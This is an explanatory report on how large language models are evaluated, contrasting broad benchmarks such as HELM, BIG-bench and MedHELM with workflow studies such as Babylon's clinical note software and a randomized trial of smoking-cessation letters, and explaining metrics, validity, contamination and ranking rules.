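# Broad Benchmarks and Workflow Studies of Large Language Models: What Each Measures and Where Each Misleads

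## What is the difference between a broad benchmark and a workflow study?

Broad benchmarks and workflow studies are the two main ways to judge a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A broad benchmark puts many models through the same fixed tests and gives each one a set of scores. A workflow study puts a model into people's actual work and measures what changes, such as how many minutes a doctor spends on each patient's record. Benchmark scores describe the model's output, so a model can score well without improving the work of the people who use it.

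### Terms

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A small one might consist of 57 acted consultations between a doctor and a patient, each paired with the note the doctor wrote afterwards. A broad benchmark, also called a holistic or multi-scenario benchmark, collects many such sets and scores every model on them under the same conditions. The best known are HELM, from Stanford University, and BIG-bench, a large collaboration organised by Google researchers. HELM calls each use case a scenario and defines it by task, domain and language. For example, one scenario could be summarising (the task) medical consultations (the domain) in English (the language). Before a general model can attempt a scenario, somebody has to set up the model, a step called adaptation, which usually means writing an instruction (the prompt) and perhaps adding a few worked examples.

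A metric is a rule that turns outputs into a number. Levenshtein distance, for example, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The distance from "no fever" to "fever" is only three, although the clinical meaning is reversed.

The corresponding number in a workflow study is the outcome measure, such as minutes per note or errors per note. The most trusted way to get it is a randomized trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without the system (on live product traffic, this is called an A/B test). *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2026) describes an early trial that Ehud Reiter and his colleagues ran on software they had built to write personalised letters advising smokers on how to quit. They randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a personalised letter, a standard letter or a thank-you note.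 Six months later they asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with a saliva test. The standard letter did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Two kinds of validity matter for any score. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures its construct, the ability or benefit that people take it to stand for, such as reasoning or usefulness. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, cites a failure of construct validity in which Asadi and colleagues found that models could get very high benchmark scores without the input data. The models picked up clues in the wording of the questions, so their scores did not measure understanding of the missing input. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts a separately measured outcome that matters. If the notes with the best metric scores are also the ones that doctors finish fastest, the metric has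 criterion validity for doctors' time.

Test leakage, usually called contamination, is the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. If a research team posts its questions and answers on a public website, and a company later trains a model on web data that includes the page, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to work them out. Companies often do not disclose what they trained on, as Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) point out in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, so outsiders can seldom rule this out. Publishing test data was normal in 2020, but Reiter observes that by 2026 some researchers were keeping theirs private to prevent contamination.

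### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Researchers had terms for the contrast between a language system's output and its effect long before chatbots. In the Cambridge technical report *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) reviewed how researchers tested such systems and concluded that the methods needed much more development. Their 1995 book on the subject separates intrinsic criteria, which concern a system's own objective, from extrinsic criteria, which concern its function in a larger "set-up", meaning the system together with the setting in which people use it.

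The book's example, reproduced in the workshop summary of Sparck Jones's talk *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, is machine translation. For the translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can fix it is an extrinsic one. If the system being evaluated includes the editors as well as the program, the speed at which they produce a finished translation becomes intrinsic, and its usefulness to the person who wanted it is extrinsic. Similarly, the time a doctor spends correcting a medical note is extrinsic to the software but intrinsic to the clinic, and it doesn't show whether the patient gets better care.

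In *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, Belz (2009) drew the now-familiar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. Intrinsic evaluation assesses a system in its own right, for example by comparing its output with a reference text. Extrinsic evaluation assesses the system's effect on something outside it, such as how well people perform a task. Belz complained that extrinsic evaluation had all but vanished. Researchers checked their automatic metrics against human ratings of quality and threw out the metrics that disagreed, but nobody checked the ratings. Belz called this a closed circle because no result could show the ratings to be wrong.

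In two experiments, intrinsic measures were a poor guide to usefulness. In one, doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but made better diagnoses from the descriptions. In the other, which covered 15 text-generating systems, eight intrinsic measures agreed well with one another, but their correlations with three measures of task performance were either not significant or negative. These are small experiments on old systems, but they show that agreement among intrinsic measures is weak evidence of usefulness.

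In *We need more extrinsic (task) evaluation!*, Reiter (2022) notes that the decline of extrinsic evaluation after 2003 coincided with the arrival of BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that automatically score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. He allows that this may be a coincidence. The other usual explanation is cost, but he points out that such studies were just as expensive twenty years earlier, when the field was much smaller and did more of them. Interest in the problem may also have declined. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 257 papers on evaluation method and found that the share examining whether better metric scores bring any practical benefit fell from 8.5% in 1981–2021 to 2.5% in 2022–2024. The later figure represents only two of 80 papers, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

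Some machine-learning texts use "extrinsic" for any downstream benchmark, that is, any test on a task such as question answering rather than a measure of how well the model predicts text. Belz also counted a test as extrinsic if it plugged a parser (a program that analyses grammar) into a search tool and checked whether the search improved, with no human user involved. Resnik and Lin (2010) describe the same procedure and add that even this kind of extrinsic evaluation may be too far removed from quality in the real world. This report uses the word more narrowly, for evaluations that measure an effect on a person's decisions, time or results, so a benchmark score counts as intrinsic even when the task looks practical.

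### One product, four evaluations

Babylon, a British company whose doctors saw patients by video, developed software in the early 2020s that wrote up consultations. A speech recogniser transcribed the conversation, a language model condensed the transcript into a note for the patient's record, and the doctor corrected the note. The published versions used BART, a summarising model far weaker than those of 2026, so the results are outdated as evidence about the technology. They are still unusually useful for understanding evaluation, because the researchers tested essentially the same product in four ways. Reiter's slides for his talk *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* present the four tests side by side. They range from the cheapest test to the one closest to real use.

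Automatic metrics are on the bottom rung. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) ran ten variants of the model on the 57 acted consultations and scored the notes with 18 metrics. They then compared each metric with the time doctors took to correct the notes, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A sensible baseline is the number of sentences in the note, which correlates with correction time at 0.41. With the consulting doctor's own note as the reference, only three metrics beat this baseline: Levenshtein distance (0.55), BertScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings (0.50), and METEOR (0.42). The rest, including every version of ROUGE, did worse. The correlations were much higher when the reference was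 the doctor's corrected version of the note, but that version is only available after the doctor has made the corrections.

Five general practitioners listened to the recordings and marked the mistakes in each note. They found on average 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions in a generated note, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in a note by the consulting doctor. These counts are far more informative than a ROUGE score, but the judges' agreement was only 0.54 on incorrect statements and 0.37 on omissions, below the conventional minimum of 0.67. Some of the disagreement came from style, since doctors who write thorough notes see omissions where those who write terse ones see none. When a senior clinician re-examined one of the human-written notes, he concluded that the "errors" the judges had marked were conditions the consulting doctor had inferred, and he found nothing wrong with the note.

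The third rung, and the first extrinsic one, is editing time on acted consultations. The five doctors took an average of 136 seconds to correct a generated note and 97 seconds to correct a human-written one. This ranks the notes, but a clinic wants to know whether correcting a generated note is faster than writing one. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021) had tried that comparison with just three doctors and three consultations. Its timings work out at about 214 seconds to write a note and 138 to correct a generated one, a saving of a little over a third. The average somewhat overstates the saving because it leaves out one occasion when a doctor became so frustrated with a generated note that they pasted in their own. The doctors also always wrote their own note first, which may have made the correcting quicker,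 although the researchers thought it could equally have slowed them down.

The highest level of evaluation measures editing time with real patients. Reiter describes one such study, from Francesco Moramarco's 2024 doctoral thesis at Aberdeen. Moramarco calculated how long 20 clinicians had been spending on their notes in real consultations. Once the software went live, he measured over seven months how long they spent correcting its notes. Correcting was 9% faster than writing. A close check of 20 notes from before the launch and 20 from after found slightly fewer mistakes in the later ones. Reiter calls the result positive but not overwhelmingly so, and doubts that a saving of this size would cover the cost of the tool. According to the slides, the saving depended on the type of consultation.

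The 9% figure and the pilot's figure of a third come from different software versions, doctors and procedures, so the gap between them is not a clean measurement. *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* (Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) gives some plausible reasons for the lower figure. The researchers interviewed Babylon's clinicians and then watched five of them use the software for three weeks, in just over 300 real consultations. Six of the seven interviewed normally typed while the patient was talking, and several had templates or shortcuts, so they had less writing time to save than the pilot's doctors, who had started from a blank page at the end of the call. The five who used the software never accepted a note without amending it, and all of them went back to typing in difficult consultations, such as those with several interlocking complaints. The share of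 the generated text that they copied ranged from 13% to 97%. For safety, the researchers had also stopped the software from writing the diagnosis and treatment plan, so the clinicians had to write that part themselves.

Saving time may not have been the main benefit. The five clinicians' rating of how easy it was to focus on the patient rose from 6.2 out of 10 before the three weeks to 8.3 after, while their rating for finishing the note within the ten-minute appointment rose only from 4.8 to 5.5. All five wanted to keep the software. Five people's opinions are weak evidence, but they suggest that a study that measures only time could miss what users value most. Better models may not have made the 9% figure obsolete. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026), a trade-press report on current products, still describes the gains for primary care physicians as relatively modest.

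### How rare workflow studies are

Studies like Moramarco's are hard to find in the research literature on language technology. Reiter tried to count what he calls impact evaluations in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Impact evaluations are a slightly broader class than workflow studies because they also include, for example, studies of how shoppers behave on a website.

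He first went through the 122 papers in the industry track of EMNLP 2024, a large conference, by hand. Ten of them reported a measured effect of a system in real use. He drew search terms from these ten, the best of which were "deployed" and "A/B test", and used them with a few others to search the titles and abstracts of all 105,850 papers in the archive as of March 2025. The search returned 537 papers, and he found on checking them that 41 reported such an effect. Four industry-track papers that the search had missed brought the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

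Reiter also uses those four missed papers to correct his count. The search missed four of the ten papers he already knew about, so it presumably missed a similar share elsewhere. Scaling up the 41 papers it found gives about 68, or 0.06%. Reiter's best estimate is 0.1%, within a range of 0.05% to 0.2%, so it rests partly on judgement, and ten papers are a small sample on which to base a correction. His conclusion still holds, because even the top of the range would mean only one paper in 500.

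Most of the 45 studies he found described the real-world result only briefly, and only 14 gave it at least half a page and a table or figure. One typical paper described its metric scores in detail, then reported in a few sentences that delivery defects had fallen by 8.79% in an A/B test. Thirty-seven of the studies were A/B tests, and 32 came from industry tracks, which makes sense because companies have users to test on and most academics do not.

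Other reviews have also found few impact evaluations. Reiter (2025), in *more on evaluating impact*, mentions a review of language technology in cancer care that covered medical journals and still found nothing close to an impact evaluation, and a survey by Burden and colleagues in which four of 125 evaluation papers dealt with real-world impact. The 0.1% figure, however, reflects the habits of one research community. Much of the archive is theory or early-stage work, for which Reiter would not expect a field study, and medical journals publish trials that the archive does not include.

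Once a benchmark exists, testing another model on it costs little more than running the model. A workflow study usually follows one system, with its own users and cases, so evaluating another system requires a new study.

| | Broad benchmark | Workflow study |
|---|---|---|
| Holds fixed | Test items, adaptation and metrics | The job and the outcome measure |
| Varies | The model | Whether people have the system to work with |
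| Reports | A score for each model on each scenario and metric | A change in the outcome measure, such as 9% less time per note |

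## How does a broad benchmark produce its scores, and what is the case for it?

HELM is a good broad benchmark to examine because its researchers documented each step from the list of possible uses to the final ranking. A team of about 50 people, led from Stanford, released it in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) describe earlier benchmarks as collections of datasets, each with one standard metric, usually accuracy. They instead started by listing what someone might want to test, then chose the part they had the resources to test, so that readers could see what they had left out.

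### Choosing what to test

The team listed possible tasks by going through the subject tracks of ACL 2022, a large language-technology conference, and writing down the standard tasks in each, from translation to correcting grammar. They divided domains by the kind of text, who wrote it and when. One combination of task, domain and language is answering questions about present-day clinical notes written by doctors in English. Another is detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt.

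The team could not test every combination of language, task and domain, so they kept to English and to tasks that users deal with directly. They tried to cover the range of tasks and the range of domains, but not every pairing of the two. They acknowledged that this could hide weaknesses in particular pairings, such as when a model detects toxic language well in general but badly in text by members of a marginalised group.

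The benchmark has 16 core scenarios. Nine test question answering, including NarrativeQA, which asks about the plots of books and films, and MMLU, which consists of exam questions. Two involve ranking search results, two involve summarising news articles, one involves judging whether film reviews are favourable, and one involves spotting toxic comments. The last, RAFT, is a collection of text-classification tasks.

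The HELM team chose its metrics in a similar way. They used conferences' calls for papers to list the qualities that AI researchers study, then kept the seven they could measure by sending text to a model and examining its output: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They excluded trustworthiness and user experience because measuring them requires knowledge of the setting in which people use the model. HELM therefore leaves out by design most of what a workflow study measures. Bommasani, Liang and Lee's post announcing HELM, *Language Models are Changing AI*, lists measures of how people interact with models among the benchmark's gaps.

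HELM measures accuracy with the usual metric for each scenario: exact match for classification and for questions with a fixed set of answers, word overlap for questions that the model answers in its own words, and ROUGE for summaries. To measure robustness, the software asks each question again with small changes, such as typos and odd capitalisation, and records the model's worst result across the versions. It measures fairness the same way, with changes such as rewording a question in another dialect. The bias and toxicity measures examine the text that a model writes, for example which professions it associates with men and women, or how often an automatic classifier flags its output as toxic. Efficiency covers the time and resources that a model needs.

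Calibration needs more explanation. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that of 1,000 sentences it labels toxic with probability 0.7, about 700 really are toxic. HELM sorts a model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

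Liang and colleagues illustrate the ECE with eight answers in two equal groups. The four least confident answers have an average probability of 0.15, but half are right, a gap of 0.35. The four most confident have an average of 0.85, and three are right, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.225. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

The team measured 98 of the 112 combinations of 16 scenarios and seven metrics, or 87.5%. Eight of the 14 missing combinations are bias and toxicity for four multiple-choice scenarios, in which the model writes no text of its own. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness for the two summarisation scenarios. The researchers doubted that changing the wording of a long article would validly measure robustness or fairness.

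Another 26 targeted scenarios test particular skills and risks in more depth, with metrics suited to each. They cover linguistic understanding, knowledge, reasoning, copying of copyrighted text, disinformation, social bias and toxic output. This brings the total to 42 scenarios, 21 of which were new to mainstream evaluations of language models.

### Running the models

Each item in a scenario consists of an input and one or more reference answers. One MMLU item is a question about which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, with the options anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The HELM software turns this item into a prompt containing a line that introduces multiple-choice questions about anatomy, five solved examples, and the new question with its answer left blank. The model should continue the prompt with the single letter D. Researchers call this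 use of solved examples few-shot prompting, or five-shot when there are five.

Every model received the same prompts. The team kept them plain to encourage models that respond to ordinary language without special wording. They knew that more elaborate prompts would have raised the scores and might have changed some of the conclusions, and their experiments showed that scores depend heavily on how a question is laid out. They ran the tests with three random selections of examples to reduce the influence of any one set.

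Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations, and ten of the models were open for anyone to download. Before HELM, the average model had published results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, even counting results the team gathered from other papers. HELM raised this to 96.0%, and technical problems prevented the rest. Some models, such as Cohere's largest, had no public results until then.

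The evaluation took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario or part of one. The models processed 17.4 million queries and about 12.2 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Access to the commercial models cost $38,001 at the prices of the time, and the open models used about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors. This was a large expense for a university group, but training just one of the models could cost millions of dollars.

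### What breadth revealed in 2022

The models in this first round are long obsolete, but their scores still show what kind of finding a broad benchmark can produce.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first overall for accuracy, robustness and fairness. But on the part of RAFT that asks whether a paper belongs in a systematic review, it scored 40.8%, while several models that were otherwise weaker reached 97.5%. A buyer who wanted a tool for sorting research papers would have learned more from that one result than from the overall ranking.

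Measuring several qualities on the same items also exposed a kind of weakness that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, at 72.6%. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the questions contained small disturbances such as typos. Such drops were exceptions, because accuracy, robustness and fairness rose and fell together across most models and scenarios.

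A targeted scenario called BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups, and some of its texts deliberately leave out the information needed to answer. On these ambiguous questions, the errors of the three most accurate models (89.5%, 48.4% and 44.9%) leaned towards common social prejudices, while those of all the other models leaned the opposite way. The pattern was less clear when the text did contain the answer. Three models is a small sample, and the others, all at 40% or below, were not far from guessing, since each question offers three answers. The result is therefore better evidence that accuracy and bias need to be measured separately than that one causes the other.

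Larger models were not reliably better, either. Within one family of models, size predicted accuracy well, but a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness although it was about a tenth of the size of TNLG v2. Apart from some small OpenAI models, it and text-davinci-002 were the only models tested that had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. Comparing them with the rest on the same tests let people outside the companies see the benefit of this training.

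Bommasani and colleagues also report that human judges rated the models' news summaries as good, and better than the reference summaries in two standard datasets. On these datasets, models could therefore raise their ROUGE scores by imitating poorer writing. Models trained on the datasets got good ROUGE scores but lower ratings from the judges. The researchers warn that automatic evaluation on these two datasets largely failed to detect differences in quality.

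### From many scores to one ranking

A table of 30 models by dozens of scores is hard to use, and most readers want a ranking. Simply averaging the scores is awkward because they mean different things. For example, a word-overlap score of 0.6 on stories doesn't indicate the same level of performance as an exact-match score of 0.6 on exam questions.

HELM's answer was to count wins. The rule is explained by its makers in the announcement of a smaller successor, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*. On each scenario, a model's win rate is the fraction of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate is the average of these fractions over all scenarios. With M models and S scenarios:

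mean win rate = (1/S) × Σ over scenarios of (number of models beaten) / (M − 1)

Units no longer matter because only the models' order on each scenario counts. The drawback, acknowledged in the announcement, is that the number means nothing on its own and depends on which other models are compared.

This dependence can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a benchmark has three scenarios and compares only two models, A and B. A wins on the first two scenarios and B on the third, so A leads by 2/3 to 1/3. Now the organisers add two more models, C and D, without retesting A or B. The order from best to worst is A, B, C, D on the first two scenarios and B, C, D, A on the third. The win rates become:

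| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 7/9 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| D | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

B now leads A by 7/9 to 2/3, although A still beats B on two of the three scenarios and none of their scores have changed. With only two models, A had one loss on the third scenario. It now has three, because both newcomers also beat it there, while B still loses only to A on the other two scenarios. Mean win rate is in effect the Borda count, a voting method that gives candidates points for each rival ranked below them. Voting theorists have long known that adding a losing candidate can change the winner of a Borda count.

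Win rates also don't reflect margins. Beating another model by a tenth of a point counts as much as beating it by 40 points, so models with nearly equal scores can have widely spread win rates.

Later HELM leaderboards do not all use the same rule. HELM Lite used the mean win rate. *HELM Arabic*, a December 2025 leaderboard by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, ranks models by their mean score, and HELM Long Context also reports a mean score, according to the summary site 4o4-ai. With a plain mean, adding C and D could not change the order of A and B. But a plain mean is open to the old objection that it averages unlike quantities, and scenarios with widely varying scores affect the ranking more than those on which all models score about the same. MedHELM, the medical version discussed below, reports both the mean win rate and the mean score. Anyone comparing two HELM rankings needs to know which rule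 each uses.

A user cannot tell from an overall score which model is best for a particular job. In HELM Lite's first results, from December 2023, GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate, but Yi, a much smaller model, was best at answering questions about stories, and Llama 2 was best at answering factual questions without a source text.

HELM Lite also measured much less than the original. It covered law, medicine and translation for the first time, but it reported only accuracy. Liang and colleagues dropped calibration because many companies no longer let outsiders see their models' probabilities, and dropped robustness and fairness because both had mostly tracked accuracy in the first round. Those reasons are sensible, but a collapse like TNLG v2's on NarrativeQA would not show up in HELM Lite. The case for HELM as a benchmark of many qualities therefore applies more to its first version than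 to later ones.

### BIG-bench: tests from hundreds of contributors

BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, also dates from 2022. Its organisers invited researchers to contribute tasks, so it reflects what hundreds of people thought would be revealing or difficult for a language model. According to the research index labindex, it has 204 tasks by 444 authors from 132 institutions. They include working out dates, evaluating logical expressions and many others that a taxonomy of user-facing applications would not have suggested. Contributors put a marker string in the task files to help developers keep the files out of training data.

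This openness produced variety that a small team could hardly match, but it did not guarantee balance. HELM's map of possible uses showed which ones it had not tested. BIG-bench had no such map, so readers could not easily tell which important uses were missing. Each BIG-bench task also came with its own standard metric, whereas HELM applied several metrics to the same items.

Unlike HELM's core design, BIG-bench had human raters attempt many of the tasks, which gave a score to compare the models with. A model's score of 62% is hard to interpret without knowing whether people typically get 60% or 95%. The comparison depends on how skilled the raters are, and a specialist may still do far better than a model that beats the average rater.

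*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how researchers used the human scores to cut the collection down to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks. They removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human score, and those that a program could not mark by multiple choice or exact match. Then they removed every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. This selection guaranteed difficulty only for the models of 2022. Because it kept only tasks with answers that are easy to mark, it also excluded open-ended writing, which is a large part of what people use language models for.

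Companies began routinely reporting BIG-Bench Hard scores in their announcements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark as a frequent stress test for reasoning in model reports. According to labindex, leading models eventually scored above 90%, and at that level a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced BIG-Bench Hard with BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which has a new and much harder task for each of the original 23. They combined the task scores using a harmonic mean, which low scores reduce more than they reduce an ordinary average. A model that gets 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. When the benchmark was released, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% by this measure, and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%.

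Those figures are out of date. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard lists Google's Gemma 4 31B at 74.4%. That model is fairly small, and the leaderboard covers only nine models, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably score higher. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) still uses the benchmark to check whether skills that a model learned in one field carry over to others. The paper describes the best models' scores as modest, which was no longer true by then, so a benchmark can still be described as hard a year or more after it has stopped being hard.

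### MedHELM: a benchmark built with clinicians

General benchmarks give little information about how well models perform in any one profession. In 2025, models scored about 99% on questions from medical licensing exams, but hospitals also want help with referral letters, billing codes and messages to patients. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, applies HELM's method to this wider range of work. It cites a finding that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient records.

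The researchers again began by listing tasks. They showed a draft list of 98 to 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, who rated its completeness at 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments. The revised list has 121 tasks in 22 groups, under five headings: clinical decisions, clinical notes, communication with patients, research, and administration. The researchers then assembled 37 benchmarks, with at least one for each group. Nineteen already existed, five were adapted from existing datasets, and 13 were new, mostly based on real patient records. Fourteen of the datasets are private, partly to protect patients and partly to keep the items out of training data.

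"Full coverage" therefore means that each of the 22 groups has at least one benchmark, not that each of the 121 tasks does. Fifteen of the groups have only one, so a model's score for scheduling staff, for example, may depend entirely on one dataset.

The benchmark tested nine models, all now outdated. They scored highest on communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1) and writing notes (0.74 to 0.85), and lowest on administration (0.53 to 0.63). DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini tied for the highest win rate, at 66%. Win rates ranged from 23% to 66%, but average scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.77, so a hospital that saw only the win rates might think the top models were nearly three times as good as the last.

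The paper also compares these rankings with those on general leaderboards. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general leaderboards to the 44th on medical tasks, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. The researchers conclude that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict performance on medical tasks. It is plausible that general scores mislead, but with nine models, a change of one place moves a model about 11 percentile points, and percentiles, like win rates, depend on which models are compared. The comparison is therefore more useful as a reason to test models on medical tasks than as a measurement of how far general scores mislead.

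For tasks with open-ended answers, such as writing a note, a jury of three language models scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the jury, the researchers asked 20 clinicians to rate 56 of the same answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between the clinicians themselves. Two older metrics, BertScore and ROUGE, reached 0.44 and 0.36. These numbers are uncertain. The earlier version of the study, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), reports a 95% confidence interval for the jury of 0.10 to 0.69, which almost completely overlaps BertScore's. It also reports that on the 31 consultation notes alone, the jury's agreement was 0.31, lower than ROUGE's 0.45. The evidence that the jury judges notes better than older metrics is therefore very weak.

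MedHELM is much closer to medical work than an exam is, but its evaluation is still intrinsic. A score of 0.85 for clinical notes means that the jury rated the notes highly or that they resembled a reference. Doctors in the study did not have to correct the notes between patients.

### HELM since June 2026

HELM was intended to be a "living benchmark" with continual updates, but some of its leaderboards have been updated more recently than others. The systems-analysis.ru wiki page *HELM Benchmark* dates the last release of the original leaderboard to November 2023 and that of HELM Lite to January 2025.

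The whole HELM project went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. According to the *Maintenance Mode Policy* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that created HELM, volunteers will maintain the software as their time allows but will not add features or new leaderboard evaluations. The existing leaderboards and code remain public. The policy says the core software should keep working for a long time, but individual scenarios and models may break because many depend on outside services that can change or close. It advises users to test whatever they plan to rely on.

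A research group can still install HELM and run a new model on the old scenarios, and the volunteers accept code that adds well-known models or scenarios. But there is no longer a central team that runs each notable new model under the same conditions and publishes the results. The official rankings only cover models up to the end of that service, so somebody choosing among the models of December 2026 has to run the tests or look elsewhere. Extending the old comparisons will also become harder, because nobody can rerun a model after a correction to the tests if its provider has withdrawn it.

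MedHELM, the medical branch of HELM, may have a longer future. According to its package page, a group of institutions that includes Stanford Medicine and Microsoft develops it independently, although it builds on HELM's software.

### The case for broad benchmarks

The main argument for a broad benchmark is that it makes models' scores comparable. When Google published its T5 model and Anthropic its 52-billion-parameter model, they reported no results on the same dataset. Even scores on the same test were not always comparable. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, some developers had first trained their model on the task and others had only given it a prompt, so a difference in scores could have come from the model or from the preparation. HELM held the preparation constant, which made it much more reasonable to attribute the difference to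 the model. Workflow studies cannot offer such a comparison across dozens of models.

Testing models under identical conditions is not always fair or realistic. Liang and colleagues note that a model may do badly under their shared setup and well under another. For HELM Arabic, Mai and colleagues switched off the "thinking" mode in which newer models reason at length before answering, and left out models that cannot work without it. The remaining models are comparable, but the ranking excludes some that a user would want to consider and shows others without a feature that many users would leave on.

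Another argument for broad benchmarks is their low cost. Bedi and colleagues estimated that running the nine models on the 35 benchmarks that MedHELM had in 2025 cost between $805 and $1,806 per model, and $11,739 in total. These figures are upper limits, since they assume that every answer is as long as the rules allow. By contrast, Moramarco's study of note-writing software took seven months to evaluate a single product. A hospital could afford to screen every plausible model with benchmarks and save its clinicians' time for the one or two that look promising.

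Grading accounted for most of the cost of testing the cheaper models. GPT-4o mini cost $39 to run and $766 to grade, because a jury of three costlier models graded its answers. Testing cheap models will therefore remain expensive unless the graders become cheaper too. The estimate leaves out the work of the clinicians and researchers who built the tests, which is large but has to be done only once.

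Because each test costs little to run, a broad benchmark can cover many situations and find failures that nobody had thought to look for. For example, no one would have set up a field trial to find out whether typos ruin one particular model's answers about stories. A company can also check thousands of prompts for toxic or biased output before any customer sees the system, whereas a workflow study would reveal the problem only after real people encountered it.

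Finally, outsiders can inspect a benchmark in ways they cannot inspect a clinic or an office. Except where data are private, HELM publishes the prompts and the models' answers alongside the scores, so readers can check whether a model got an answer wrong, refused to give one, or gave the right one in a form that the marking program did not recognise. Bommasani and colleagues made this transparency central to their case for HELM at a time when companies often published scores without the prompts that produced them.

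Stanford produced the HELM Arabic leaderboard with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. That gives outsiders an obvious reason to check the results, and the published prompts and answers let them do so. A correction notice appeared on 3 June 2026, two days after HELM went into maintenance mode. In two of the tests, a bug had left out the passages that some questions referred to, so the models had answered those questions without the text. The notice does not identify who found the bug, but it links to the public record of the code changes, and anyone can check the published prompts for the missing passages. Mai and colleagues corrected the error in a new version of the leaderboard, and some scores changed slightly.

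## How is a model tested inside people's work, and what is the case for it?

A workflow study estimates an effect, which is the outcome with the system minus the outcome without it. If support staff resolve 63% of their cases with an assistant and would have resolved 60% without it, the effect is three percentage points. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same case, because staff handle it either with the assistant or without it. They therefore have to estimate the missing outcome, and study designs differ mainly in how good that estimate is.

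### Study designs

Reiter sorts studies of real-world impact into four designs: clinical trials, A/B tests, before-and-after studies and observational studies.

A randomized trial compares people who get the system with people who, by chance, do not. Any other differences between the groups are also due to chance, and statistical tests can allow for them. The trial of smoking letters mentioned earlier worked this way. Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, describe contacting 7,427 smokers, of whom 2,553 agreed to take part. After six months, 154 people said they had quit, but only 99 of them gave a saliva sample, and the tests confirmed that 89 had quit. The confirmed quit rates were 3.5% for the personalised letter (30 of 857), 4.4% for the standard letter (37 of 846) and 2.6% for the thank-you note (22 of 850).

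With three groups, the researchers could separate the effect of getting a letter from the effect of personalising it. The standard letter did better than the thank-you note, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.047, or 0.069 after adjusting for differences such as the number of heavy smokers). Personalising the letter, which was the purpose of the software, had no detectable benefit. A small benefit is possible, since the 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts is about −2.7 to +1.0 percentage points.

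The personalised letter did better on other measures. Of its recipients, 67% remembered it, compared with 44% for the standard letter, and 30% kept it, compared with 19%. In a study that measured only these reactions, the software would have looked successful.

The trial did not show why personalising failed. Perhaps hearing from the doctor mattered more than the letter's content, or a four-page questionnaire revealed too little about each smoker. The software's rules may also have been poor, since only about a third of the personalised letters included practical tips on quitting, whereas every standard letter did. Or the personalised letters may have helped some groups of smokers that were too small for the trial to detect the effect. A health service could decide whether to use the software without knowing the reason, but the developers needed to know it. The trial took 20 months and cost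 about £75,000, or £30 per smoker.

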